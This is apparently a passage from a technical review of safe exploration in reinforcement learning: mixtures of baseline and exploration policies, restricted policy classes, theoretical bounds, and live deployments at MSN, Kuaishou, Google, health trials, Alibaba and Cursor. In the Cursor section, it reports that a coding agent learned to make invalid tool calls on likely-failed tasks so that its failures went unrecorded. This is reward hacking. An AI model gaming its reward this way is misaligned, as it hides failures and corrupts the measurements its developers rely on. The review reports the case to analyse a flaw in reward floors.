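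The formula requires c to be an upper limit that the developers know *before* the first exploratory visit. They know it for the mild policy above because that policy changes only the last exercise, whose reward is between 0 and 1. The visit can therefore lose at most 1 point, provided that it doesn't discourage the learner from coming back. For a policy that changes earlier exercises, the only limit that always holds is the baseline's whole return.

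None of the methods above solves this problem. Water-filling and SEPEC either allow for the worst possible rewards or rely on ranges that the developers supply. Douglas and colleagues set no safety floor. Cohen and colleagues estimate returns from logged data, and Najib and colleagues from a model trained on such data, so both have the least evidence about new actions. SaVeR assumes that the developers know the baseline's score on the safety measure, but not any other policy's.

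The developers can still start with the share that is safe in the worst case and raise it once they have measured the loss from exploring. Suppose the first deployment, with α = 0.01, yields 100 exploratory visits that average 0.5 points less than baseline visits. If the developers treat the baseline's return as known and assume only that totals lie between 0 and 10, a 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the true average loss is about 1.7 points. The next deployment could then use a share of nearly 6 per cent, as long as the exploration policy and the mix of learners stayed the same. If the developers switched to a more ambitious exploration policy, they would have to start again at 1 per cent.

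## When the deployed policy must come from a restricted class

Every rule for setting α assumes that the service can deploy the resulting mixture. But a system's *policy class*, the set of policies it is able or allowed to deploy, sometimes contains two policies without containing their mixtures.

The deployed policy may have to come from a restricted class for several reasons. A regulator may require that learners in the same situation get the same exercise, which rules out a random draw. The service may have room for only one network of a fixed form, which may be unable to reproduce the mixture whatever its parameters. An auditor may want to approve a single policy whose behaviour in each state is on record, but a mixture's behaviour also depends on an earlier draw. The serving software may also be unable to give different users different policies. Douglas and colleagues add that on recommendation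 platforms, the software may not have personalised action probabilities when it serves a recommendation, and building a special data-collecting policy for each candidate can cost too much.

Without mixing, safe exploration may be impossible. Suppose the class contains only the baseline, which earns 8 points per visit, and the listening course, which might earn nothing. If every deployment must average at least 7.6 points per visit, no algorithm can try the course and still guarantee this. Running the course in one deployment out of 50 would keep the long-run average at 7.84 or above, but all 10,000 visits in that deployment might earn nothing.

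### A single policy with the same return

If the class allows random choices in each state, developers can replace an episode mixture with one policy that has the same return. Let P_b(s) and P_e(s) be the probabilities that a visit reaches state s under the baseline and the exploration policy, counting the step number as part of the state. In state s, the equivalent policy follows the exploration policy with probability

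αP_e(s) / [ (1 − α)P_b(s) + αP_e(s) ]

and the baseline otherwise.

Suppose α = 0.02 and the exploration policy reaches a certain state in 90 per cent of visits, while the baseline reaches it in 1 per cent. Of 10,000 visits under the episode mixture, about 9,800 follow the baseline, and 98 of those reach the state. The other 200 follow the exploration policy, and 180 of those reach it. The exploration policy therefore accounts for 180 of the 278 visits that reach the state, so the equivalent policy follows it there about 65 per cent of the time. In a state that both policies reach equally often, the equivalent policy follows the exploration policy only 2 per cent of the time.

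The returns match because, at every step of the visit, each state and action occurs as often under one method as under the other. Both methods start with the same learners. If they reach each state with the same frequency at one step, the formula makes them choose each action there with the same frequency, so their state frequencies also match at the next step. This argument requires the learner's response to depend only on the current state and action.

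In the original language service, the state includes the exercises done so far, and the equivalent policy gives a listening exercise first in 2 per cent of visits. Only the exploration policy could have given that exercise, so the equivalent policy always continues the listening course after it. After a reading exercise, it continues with reading. It therefore gives the full listening course exactly as often as the episode mixture does.

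However, developers don't know the visit probabilities. They can estimate the baseline's probabilities from its logs, but the exploration policy's depend on how learners respond to exercises they have never had. Errors in these estimates can break the safety guarantee. If the developers use the 65 per cent figure but the baseline actually reaches the state in 30 per cent of visits, about 3,120 of 10,000 visits will reach it, and the policy will explore in about 2,000 of those instead of 180.

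### Averaging and distillation

Averaging the two policies' actions can be unsafe or prevent useful exploration, even though it may seem easier. Suppose a car's baseline steers 20 degrees left around an obstacle and its exploration policy steers 20 degrees right. Either action may be safe, but an equal average drives the car straight into the obstacle. If the exploration policy has a weight of α = 0.02, the average is 19.2 degrees left, which may be harmless, but the car never tries the route on the right, so developers learn nothing about it.

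Averaging network parameters has a similar problem. In a simple network that computes the log-odds of an action as a weighted sum of features, averaging the parameters averages the log-odds, not the probabilities. If the baseline gives a listening exercise with probability 0.1 per cent and the exploration policy with probability 99.9 per cent, a 2 per cent mixture gives the exercise about 2.1 per cent of the time. A network whose parameters are averaged with the same weights gives it only 0.13 per cent of the time. With more layers, even averaging two identical policies can fail. A network that multiplies its input by 1 twice computes the same function as one that multiplies it by −1 twice, but averaging their parameters equally gives a network that multiplies by 0 twice and always outputs 0.

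Drawing one set of parameters from a distribution for each episode and keeping it throughout does mix policies. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* includes policies of this kind. The inverse propensity weight is then a ratio of the probabilities of drawing those parameters, so it doesn't multiply over the steps. But if the class allows only bell-shaped distributions over parameters, it is still not closed under mixing, because a mixture of two distant bell curves has two peaks.

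*Distillation* trains one policy to imitate another system's recorded choices. Given enough records of an episode mixture, a flexible network would learn the 65 per cent figure above without anyone calculating visit probabilities. But someone would first have to run the mixture to collect these records, perhaps in a simulator or a limited trial where the restriction doesn't apply.

The distilled policy can lose much of what made the mixture useful:

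- If the network sees only the learner's level and the step number, it can't tell which visits began with a listening exercise. When learners stay to the end, it learns to explore 2 per cent of the time at every exercise, like a step mixture. The guaranteed return falls from 7.84 to about 6.5, and the full listening course practically disappears.
- If the network must be deterministic and copies the most common choice, it always starts with a reading exercise. It never enters the listening course, so exploration stops altogether.
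- If the network wrongly departs from the baseline 1 per cent of the time at each exercise, it does so in nearly 10 per cent of visits. That is about five times the intended share of exploration.

The mixture's floor therefore doesn't carry over automatically, and the distilled policy needs its own safety test.

### How determinism slows exploration

A ban on random choices also increases the number of deployments needed to find a good policy. Huang and colleagues prove this for linear models with d features and episodes of H steps. The worst case requires on the order of dH deployments if each must run one deterministic policy, but only about H, ignoring logarithmic factors, if each may run any policy, including a mixture. These bounds don't require the deployed policies to meet a safety floor.

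Their hard examples resemble a path with many side branches. At each step, the system has d choices. One continues along the main path, and the others lead into side branches where the chance of success is 50 per cent. A single side branch, somewhere along the path, has slightly better odds, and the system has to find it. (The number of features in this example is proportional to d.)

The lower bound for deterministic policies uses an example in which the main path is known but the better branch is not. A deterministic policy always ends up in the same branch, so each deployment tests only one branch, however many users it serves. With d = 10 and H = 10, the example has 9 × 9 = 81 side branches. Huang and colleagues prove that an algorithm with fewer than 41 deployments picks the wrong policy at least 10 per cent of the time in some version of the problem. A randomised policy could divide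 10,000 visits among all 81 branches in a single deployment, testing each about 123 times.

This advantage requires a varied exploration policy. If developers mix a fixed deterministic baseline with one deterministic exploration policy, each deployment still tests only one new branch.

For the second bound, the system doesn't know the main path either. Randomisation lets it try many routes at once, but the number of routes grows by a factor of d with every unknown step. With ten choices per step, 10,000 visits can cover all routes only about four steps ahead. The system must use the results of those visits to find the right path that far, then explore further in the next deployment. Huang and colleagues give a medical example in which patients may refuse to continue if an early stage of treatment doesn't work, leaving too little data to improve the next stage.

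The exact bound is more than (H − 2) / (2⌈log_d(NH)⌉) deployments of N episodes each, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For d = 10, N = 10,000 and H = 100, that is at least 9 deployments, compared with at least 446 under the deterministic bound. For a service with ten exercises per visit (H = 10), the formula gives 0.8, so it places no useful limit on the number of deployments.

Huang and colleagues also provide algorithms that nearly match both bounds. For d = H = 10, the deterministic algorithm needs at least 2dH + 1 = 201 deployments, while the one that may deploy mixtures needs H = 10. At one deployment a week, that is nearly four years compared with ten weeks. But the second algorithm may have to collect a very large number of samples per deployment, because part of its required sample size grows as 1/ν¹⁴, where ν measures how well any policy can reach the least accessible combination of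 features. Halving ν multiplies that part by 16,384. *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) presents an algorithm that also uses H deployments and needs on the order of d²H⁵/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithms, which is close to optimal.

Faster data collection cannot always replace policy updates. *Sample-Efficiency in Multi-Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that, for some problems with linear approximations of dimension d, an algorithm with a practical amount of data needs a number of batches that grows at least as fast as log log d. This growth is extremely slow, but it means no fixed number of batches is enough for every d.

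### Ways to explore within the rules

Some classes do allow mixing. A class is *convex* if it contains every weighted average of its members' action probabilities. For example, suppose a policy must choose a reading exercise with probability at least one half in every state. If two policies obey this rule, so does any weighted average of them, and so does the single policy equivalent to their episode mixture.

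The rule has to apply to each state separately. Suppose instead that a policy must give listening exercises with the same probability in every state. A step mixture obeys this rule because it averages the policies with fixed weights. The policy equivalent to an episode mixture may break it, because its weights change from state to state.

Another option is to randomise across users. Huang and colleagues point out that a randomised experiment on a population amounts to deploying a mixture of deterministic policies. If the software can't make random draws, it may be able to hash each account number and use the result to send 2 per cent of accounts to the exploration policy. Every decision is then reproducible, and an auditor can check the two deterministic policies and the assignment rule. This doesn't help if the rules require similar learners to be treated equally, or if the software can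 run only one policy for everybody.

A deterministic policy can also limit its exploration to a few situations. Suppose learners with a particular first language account for 4 per cent of visits, and the developers give the listening course only to them. The other visits don't change and no visit can earn more than 10 points, so the loss is at most 0.04 × 10 = 0.4 points per visit, and the return stays at or above 7.6. The developers can calculate this limit from the baseline's logs. However, they collect data on the course from only one group, and that group bears all the risk.

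Douglas and colleagues consider three families of policies for services that can't deploy the data-collecting policies their theory recommends. Each family uses estimated rewards and has one setting that moves it from always choosing the action with the highest estimate to choosing uniformly among all actions. They call the policies in between "soft-greedy". They tested the families in a simulation with 100,000 items, where the policy to be evaluated chose uniformly among the 200 items with the highest estimated rewards. The table gives the mean squared error of the inverse propensity estimate at each family's best setting.

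| Family | Probability of an action | Error, 1,000 observations | Error, 100,000 observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | equal for the k highest estimates, otherwise 0 | 3.93 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.20 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Power-normalised | proportional to the estimate raised to a power | 5.04 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.21 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Softmax | proportional to e^(sharpness × estimate) | 1.94 × 10⁻³ | 2.49 × 10⁻⁶ |

Top-k did best, with k = 181 for the smaller sample and k = 249 for the larger one, both close to the 200 items that mattered. Softmax had nearly 50 times the error of top-k in both cases. Douglas and colleagues suggest setting k near the number of actions that the policy under evaluation is likely to use. When that policy is unknown, they recommend moderate rather than extreme greediness, to avoid missing actions.

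The simulation measured accuracy without a safety floor, and a strict floor makes these families much less useful for exploration. Suppose the estimated rewards are 0.8 for reading, 0.7 for listening and 0.3 for speaking, and the baseline always gives reading exercises. The developers want to keep at least 98 per cent of the baseline's reward whatever the true rewards are. Top-1 never explores, and top-2 gives listening exercises half the time, which is too often to meet the requirement. Softmax can meet it with a sharpness of about 39, but nearly all the exploration then goes to listening, and speaking exercises come up only about once in 290 million decisions. A mixture could meet the same requirement while giving listening and speaking exercises 1 per cent of the time each.

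### Learning the best permitted policy

Researchers in *agnostic reinforcement learning* study how much data a system needs to do nearly as well as the best policy in a given class, without assuming that the class contains the best possible policy. Jia, Li and colleagues analyze classes of deterministic policies in *When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (2023). In the worst case, the amount of data needed is proportional to the smallest of three numbers: the number of policies in the class, the number of state-action pairs, and the number of possible action sequences.

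Many classes are easier than this. Jia and colleagues measure a class by its *spanning capacity*, the largest number of state-action pairs that its policies could reach at any one step in a deterministic environment. For example, each permitted policy might give a listening exercise in one specific state and reading exercises everywhere else. With ten exercises, there are 1,024 possible sequences of the two types, and the class may contain millions of policies, but its spanning capacity is only 11.

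The system can learn this class with ten exploratory policies. The first gives everybody a listening exercise at step 1, the second at step 2, and so on. Since a visit under any permitted policy contains at most one listening exercise, these data are enough to evaluate the whole class. But the ten policies aren't in the class, because each gives listening exercises in many states. Jia and colleagues allow the system to explore with any policy and use the class only as the standard for the final result. A service that may deploy only permitted policies can't explore with these ten.

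A small spanning capacity is necessary and sufficient for efficient learning when a simulator can start from any state, as *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also explains. It isn't sufficient when the system learns from real users. Jia and colleagues construct a problem with an enormous number of "combination locks", each of which requires a long sequence of correct actions. Users rarely arrive at the same lock twice, so the system can't build on an earlier attempt, and the data needed can grow exponentially with H.

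An additional *sunflower* condition makes learning efficient again. It requires every permitted policy to behave like one of a small set of core policies, except after passing through a few listed states. Data from the core policies cover most of what any permitted policy does, and the system can study the listed states separately. The core policies may again lie outside the class.

Policy completeness, a different kind of closure, is also insufficient. A policy class is complete if, for any permitted policy and any step, it also contains a policy that takes the best action at that step, assuming the original policy acts afterwards. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) prove that even with this property and a simulator, some problems require an exponential amount of data for deterministic algorithms that must return a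 permitted policy. Without completeness, Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration can fail to find the best permitted policy, even when the system can restart from a good range of states.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues find an efficient method for one type of problem, in which a small number of hidden states produces everything the system observes. The method requires restarts from a broad range of states and the ability to return to any state seen before. Developers may have both in a simulator, but a live service can't return a learner to the moment before an exercise.

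None of these results on agnostic learning includes a safety floor. Conservative OPTIMIST, from *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, comes closer to safe exploration within a class. Like Wu and colleagues' Conservative UCB, it explores only when its cumulative budget allows, but it chooses among whole permitted policies instead of single actions. It estimates the policies' returns by weighting all the data collected so far. Azize and Gaizi (2021) describe an earlier version of the algorithm in *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling*.

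If the baseline is in the class, the algorithm deploys only policies from the class. Azize and Gaizi prove that regret relative to the best permitted policy grows as √T over T episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors. But for policies with continuous parameters, computing time grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

The guarantee protects only the cumulative reward, not the reward in each episode. It also requires all permitted policies to overlap enough that data from some can be used to evaluate the others. Deterministic policies that choose different actions in the same state don't overlap, so the proof generally doesn't cover the classes for which mixing is forbidden. Drawing parameters at random can restore the overlap, but only if the rules permit this.

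Azize and Gaizi's experiment also shows what happens when the policy class suits the task poorly. A simulated manager ordered stock each month, and the best policy was to order up to a target whenever stock fell below a threshold, but the learning algorithm could use only linear policies. Without the safety check, it did worse than the baseline throughout, while the conservative version stayed close to the baseline. The baseline was a threshold policy, so it appears to have been outside the linear class, although the theory requires the class to include it.

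| Result | Policies allowed during exploration | Safety floor | Condition for efficient learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, deterministic case | any deterministic policy | none | linear model |
| Jia and colleagues | any policy | none | small spanning capacity and the sunflower condition |
| Conservative OPTIMIST | permitted policies only | cumulative reward | overlap between permitted policies |

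For classes that exclude mixtures, none of these works proves that a system can find a nearly best permitted policy with a practical amount of data while deploying only permitted policies and keeping every deployment above a floor. The example of the baseline and the untested listening course shows that no such guarantee can hold for every class. A guarantee would need a further condition, such as a chain of permitted policies in which each step has a known limit on its possible loss. It remains unproved whether small spanning capacity and the sunflower condition would then be enough.

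## What deployed systems report

The companies and clinical teams that have published accounts of live exploration were all free to randomise, so they did not face the difficulties of a restricted policy class. None used a plain episode mixture with a fixed baseline. Most make a new random draw at every decision and keep updating the policy they follow when not exploring.

### A third of the requests to a news page

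*Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) describes Microsoft's Decision Service, which learned how to arrange articles on the MSN homepage. Editors selected and ranked a few dozen articles at a time. The service used ε-greedy, picking at random among the editors' articles with 33 per cent probability on each request and otherwise following the policy it had learned so far. It updated that policy every five minutes. The service treated each request as a separate decision, so step and episode mixtures were the same.

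A 33 per cent share of random choices could, in the worst case, lose a third of all clicks. This was unlikely on MSN because the random choices came from articles that editors had approved, and editors could lock important stories in place. Microsoft compared the service with the editors' ordering in a two-week A/B test, which assigns users to two versions at random. Clicks per view rose by more than 25 per cent in one part of the page and by 5.3 per cent in another with ten times the traffic. Longer-term measures, such as the number of visits per user, held steady or improved. MSN made the service its default for logged-in readers in early 2016.

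Heavy exploration also produces useful data quickly on a news site. With 20 articles and 1,000 requests per second, exploring on 33 per cent of requests shows each article at random about 5,000 times in five minutes. The site needs these data because its policies soon go out of date. In a test on logged data, a policy trained on one day got 73 per cent as many clicks the next day as a policy trained on that next day, and 46 per cent as many the day after.

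The A/B test compared a system that learns with one that doesn't, so it doesn't show how many clicks were lost to exploration or whether exploring on 5 per cent of requests would have done better. If random articles drew 80 per cent as many clicks as the editors' choices, the learned policy must have gained about 47 per cent on the requests it controlled for the whole system to gain 25 per cent. Exploration would then have cancelled nearly half of the learned policy's gain. Agarwal and colleagues also report an 18 per cent rise in revenue for an advertising company, TrackRevenue. The baseline there was another ε-greedy system that ignored information about the user, so the figure measures the value of that information.

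### Random videos and new videos

Kuaishou, a Chinese video app with over 300 million daily users, tried a purer form of random exploration in April and May 2022. *KuaiRand* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports that each time the app prepared a list of videos for one of the chosen users, it had a fixed probability of replacing one of them with a video drawn at random from a pool of 7,583. The researchers had removed advertisements and other spam from the pool. The procedure is a step mixture in which each list is a step. Users did not know about the replacements.

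For commercial reasons, Gao and colleagues do not disclose the probability of inserting a random video, but their counts allow a rough estimate of how often users saw one. Over a month, 27,285 users received about 1.2 million random videos and 322 million ordinary recommendations. Kuaishou inserted the random videos on only 17 of the 31 days. If viewing was steady across the month, about 0.7 per cent of the videos these users saw on those 17 days were random.

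Gao and colleagues do not report whether showing random videos made the service worse for users. Others could estimate this, because the data include likes, viewing time and ten other responses to both random and ordinary videos. But the estimate would miss people who left because of the random videos before receiving ten of them, since the researchers started with over 200,000 users and kept only those who had received at least ten.

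The benefits of exploration come later than the losses and go partly to other users. Su, Wang and colleagues write in *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) that ordinary A/B tests therefore often show a neutral or negative effect. They ran their own tests at Google, on a short-video platform with billions of users. In an ordinary test, both groups choose from the same videos, so when the exploring group makes a new video popular, the control group gets it too. This helps the control group and violates the safety guarantee's assumption that episodes don't affect one another.

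Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users. For example, 5 per cent of users might have access to only 5 per cent of the videos. The system reserved some of the exploring group's recommendations for new and little-watched videos. A video stopped qualifying for these places once enough viewers had responded well to it, and only later responses counted towards the results. In the exploring group, 119 per cent more videos than in the control group went on to receive over 100 positive responses within a week. About 50 per cent more passed each of several thresholds between 10,000 and 10 million responses within three months.

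To test whether viewers benefit from a larger supply of successful videos, the researchers hid part of the catalogue from some users for four weeks. The number of satisfied daily users, which they predicted from surveys, fell roughly in proportion to the loss of successful videos. From this they hypothesize that adding such videos would raise satisfaction, but they warn that the effect may level off. They give no satisfaction figure for the reserved places themselves.

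Su and colleagues tested a second method on 0.3 per cent of traffic for six weeks. The method, a form of Thompson sampling, ranks videos by scores drawn at random from the plausible values. Positive responses to new videos rose by 1.2 to 2.6 per cent, depending on how new the videos were, and the number of satisfied daily users also rose compared with a control group of the same size.

The 0.3 per cent is a share of users, and all of their lists were partly random. The test therefore worked like an episode mixture, with each user's whole time in the test as one episode. Even if the new method had been worthless, the platform would have lost at most 0.3 per cent of its total reward, apart from any effects on other users.

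Su and colleagues report that exploration usually gets 1 to 5 per cent of traffic, which is often too little to change what a model learns from everyone's data. In another test, they trained one model only on an exploring group's data and another only on a control group's data, then ran both without exploration. Users were more satisfied with the first model, and the difference grew over three months. This is the clearest evidence from a live system that exploratory data improve a policy, because neither group in the final comparison was exploring.

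### Probability limits in health trials

Trials of health apps also explore so that researchers can analyse the results afterwards. *Personalized HeartSteps*, a 2019 design for an app that encourages physical activity, keeps the probability of sending a suggestion away from 0 and 1. It does this so that researchers can evaluate other policies from the data, and so that the algorithm doesn't lock itself into one policy.

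*reBandit* (2024) gives the limits for MiWaves, a trial of an app meant to reduce cannabis use. The probability of sending a prompt always stays between 0.2 and 0.8. It has the form

π(prompt) = 0.2 + 0.6q,

where q lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the estimated benefit of a prompt. Since 0.2 + 0.6q = 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × q, this is exactly a step mixture with α = 0.4, in which the exploration policy flips a fair coin. The same calculation gives α = 0.2 for limits of 0.1 and 0.9. *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care* (2022) used those limits in simulations to prepare for another trial, Oralytics.

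These shares are large, but the choice is only whether to send a prompt. The main risk is that too many prompts annoy people or lose their effect, and the Oralytics algorithm subtracts a penalty from the reward to discourage excessive prompting.

Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, describe how Oralytics worked. Between September 2023 and July 2024, 79 dental patients in Los Angeles each used an electric toothbrush and an app for 70 days. Twice a day, the algorithm used a new random draw to decide whether to send each patient a prompt. It updated its policy weekly from all patients' data.

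To test whether the algorithm had learned anything, Trella and colleagues simulated the trial 500 times for each of 16 situations, setting the effect of prompts in that situation to zero. The real results differed clearly from these simulations in some situations. For example, evening prompts seemed to help patients who had brushed poorly, received few prompts and not opened the app the day before. The algorithm also appeared to have learned that prompts help in a similar morning situation, but the simulations produced the same pattern by chance. The researchers did not compare the patients' brushing with that of a separate group, and they left the main health results to another analysis. They planned a randomised second phase for spring 2025.

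*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) describes how both trials were monitored. The checks never found a probability outside its limits, and the problems they did find came from ordinary software faults. Some Oralytics patients received blank schedules, and a MiWaves participant received a decision meant for someone else. When the MiWaves algorithm failed to make a decision, the system chose between the two actions with equal probability. A random fallback is reasonable when both actions are acceptable, but a service that sets doses would need to fall back on its baseline.

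*Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026), a design for a future activity app, still includes probability limits, for the same reasons as the 2019 design.

The trials show that this amount of randomisation is practical, but they are too small to rule out rare harm. If a serious harm affected nearly 4 per cent of users, a trial with 79 participants would have a 5 per cent chance of including no cases. The trials also provide little evidence about long sequences. MiWaves made 14 decisions a week for each participant. If the probability of a prompt stayed at its upper limit, a participant would have about a 4 per cent chance of receiving a prompt at every decision in a week. At the lower limit, the chance would be about one in six billion.

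### Bids that stay close to the baseline

Alibaba's system for automated advertising bids kept its exploration close to the baseline's actions. The system spends each advertiser's budget over a series of steps, called an episode. Earlier developers had trained bidding policies in simulators because they considered live training unsafe. Mou, Huo and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding*, found that their simulator predicted live performance poorly. Of ten policies, the one ranked first in simulation lost 2.5 per cent in a live A/B test, and the one ranked seventh did best, gaining 4.4 per cent.

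Mou and colleagues therefore explored on the live system. In each episode, their method varied the bids during one block of consecutive steps and used the baseline's bids the rest of the time. Each varied bid had to stay within a fixed distance of the baseline's bid, and doubling the length of the block halved that distance. The researchers capped the expected loss at 5 per cent of the baseline's return. Their proof assumes that a change in a bid can reduce later rewards only at a limited, known rate.

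In a live test with 1,300 advertisers, exploration that favoured bids the policy in training rated highly reduced the value of the advertising they won by 1.83 per cent compared with the baseline. A simpler version that added random noise to the bids reduced it by 3.32 per cent. Both losses were within the limit, but they are averages over advertisers, so a loss of 1.83 per cent could mean that one advertiser in 20 lost 37 per cent and the rest lost nothing.

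Mou and colleagues collected data from 10,000 advertisers and tested the resulting policies on 1,500. The first policy, trained only on data from the established method, did 3.2 per cent better than that method. After three rounds of exploration, the policy did 3.75 per cent better. The extra gain was only about half a percentage point, and they give no margin of error for it. They also did not test whether more data from the established method would have produced the same improvement.

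*Trajectory-wise Iterative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Auto-bidding* (2024), which received funding from Alibaba, also describes a method that alternates between training and safe exploration.

### Coding assistants that learn from their users

Language-model products have recently started to learn from live use, but their developers have published little about exploration. In September 2025, Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, described how it trains Tab, a model that suggests code as the user types. Cursor releases a new version and collects data for the next training step within two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and its acceptance rate was 28 per cent higher.

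*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. Cursor can release a new version every five hours, after checking it on standard tests. In an A/B test, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 per cent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 per cent.

Jackson and colleagues mention no exploration policy or exploration share. Language models usually generate text partly at random, which produces some variety, but Cursor describes no rule that keeps unusual answers above a minimum probability. The results therefore show that frequent training on live data can improve a product, but not how much exploration is needed.

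One of their examples also shows a weakness of any floor on measured reward. Composer uses tools, for instance to read files, and Cursor originally discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because these calls went unpenalized. A floor on average recorded reward would not have detected this, since the failures were missing from the record. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures.

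### Missing costs and missing failures

The table leaves out Cursor, which discloses no exploration share or limit.

| System | When it makes a random choice | Share or limit | Comparison | Reported cost of exploring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSN | each request | 33% | editors' order | not separated from the overall gain |
| Kuaishou | each list of videos | withheld; roughly 0.7% of views | none | none given |
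| Google, ranking test | each list, for a selected group of users | 0.3% of traffic | usual ranking method | no net loss of satisfied users |
| MiWaves | each decision about a prompt | at least 20% for each action | none | none given |
| Alibaba | each bid in one part of an episode | expected loss of at most 5% | baseline bids | 1.83% |

Only Alibaba's researchers measured the performance lost to exploration separately from the benefit of learning. They were also the only ones to compare two ways of exploring on live users, but they measured how much performance each method lost, not how fast a system learned from it. No team compared a step mixture with an episode mixture, or tried the kind of long sequence of unfamiliar actions that the language service's developers want to test.

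Companies also choose which results to publish. Agarwal and colleagues mention that they and others have had failures when deploying learning systems, and that such failures typically go unpublished. This can make a useless method look successful. Suppose 40 companies test exploration methods that have no real effect, each using the usual two-sided test at the 5 per cent level. On average, one of them will find a significant improvement by chance, and if only that company publishes, readers won't see the other 39 results.

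Clinical trials offer some protection against this. Oralytics had funding from the US National Institutes of Health, which requires teams to register a trial and its design in advance. If the trial fails, a public record of it still exists.
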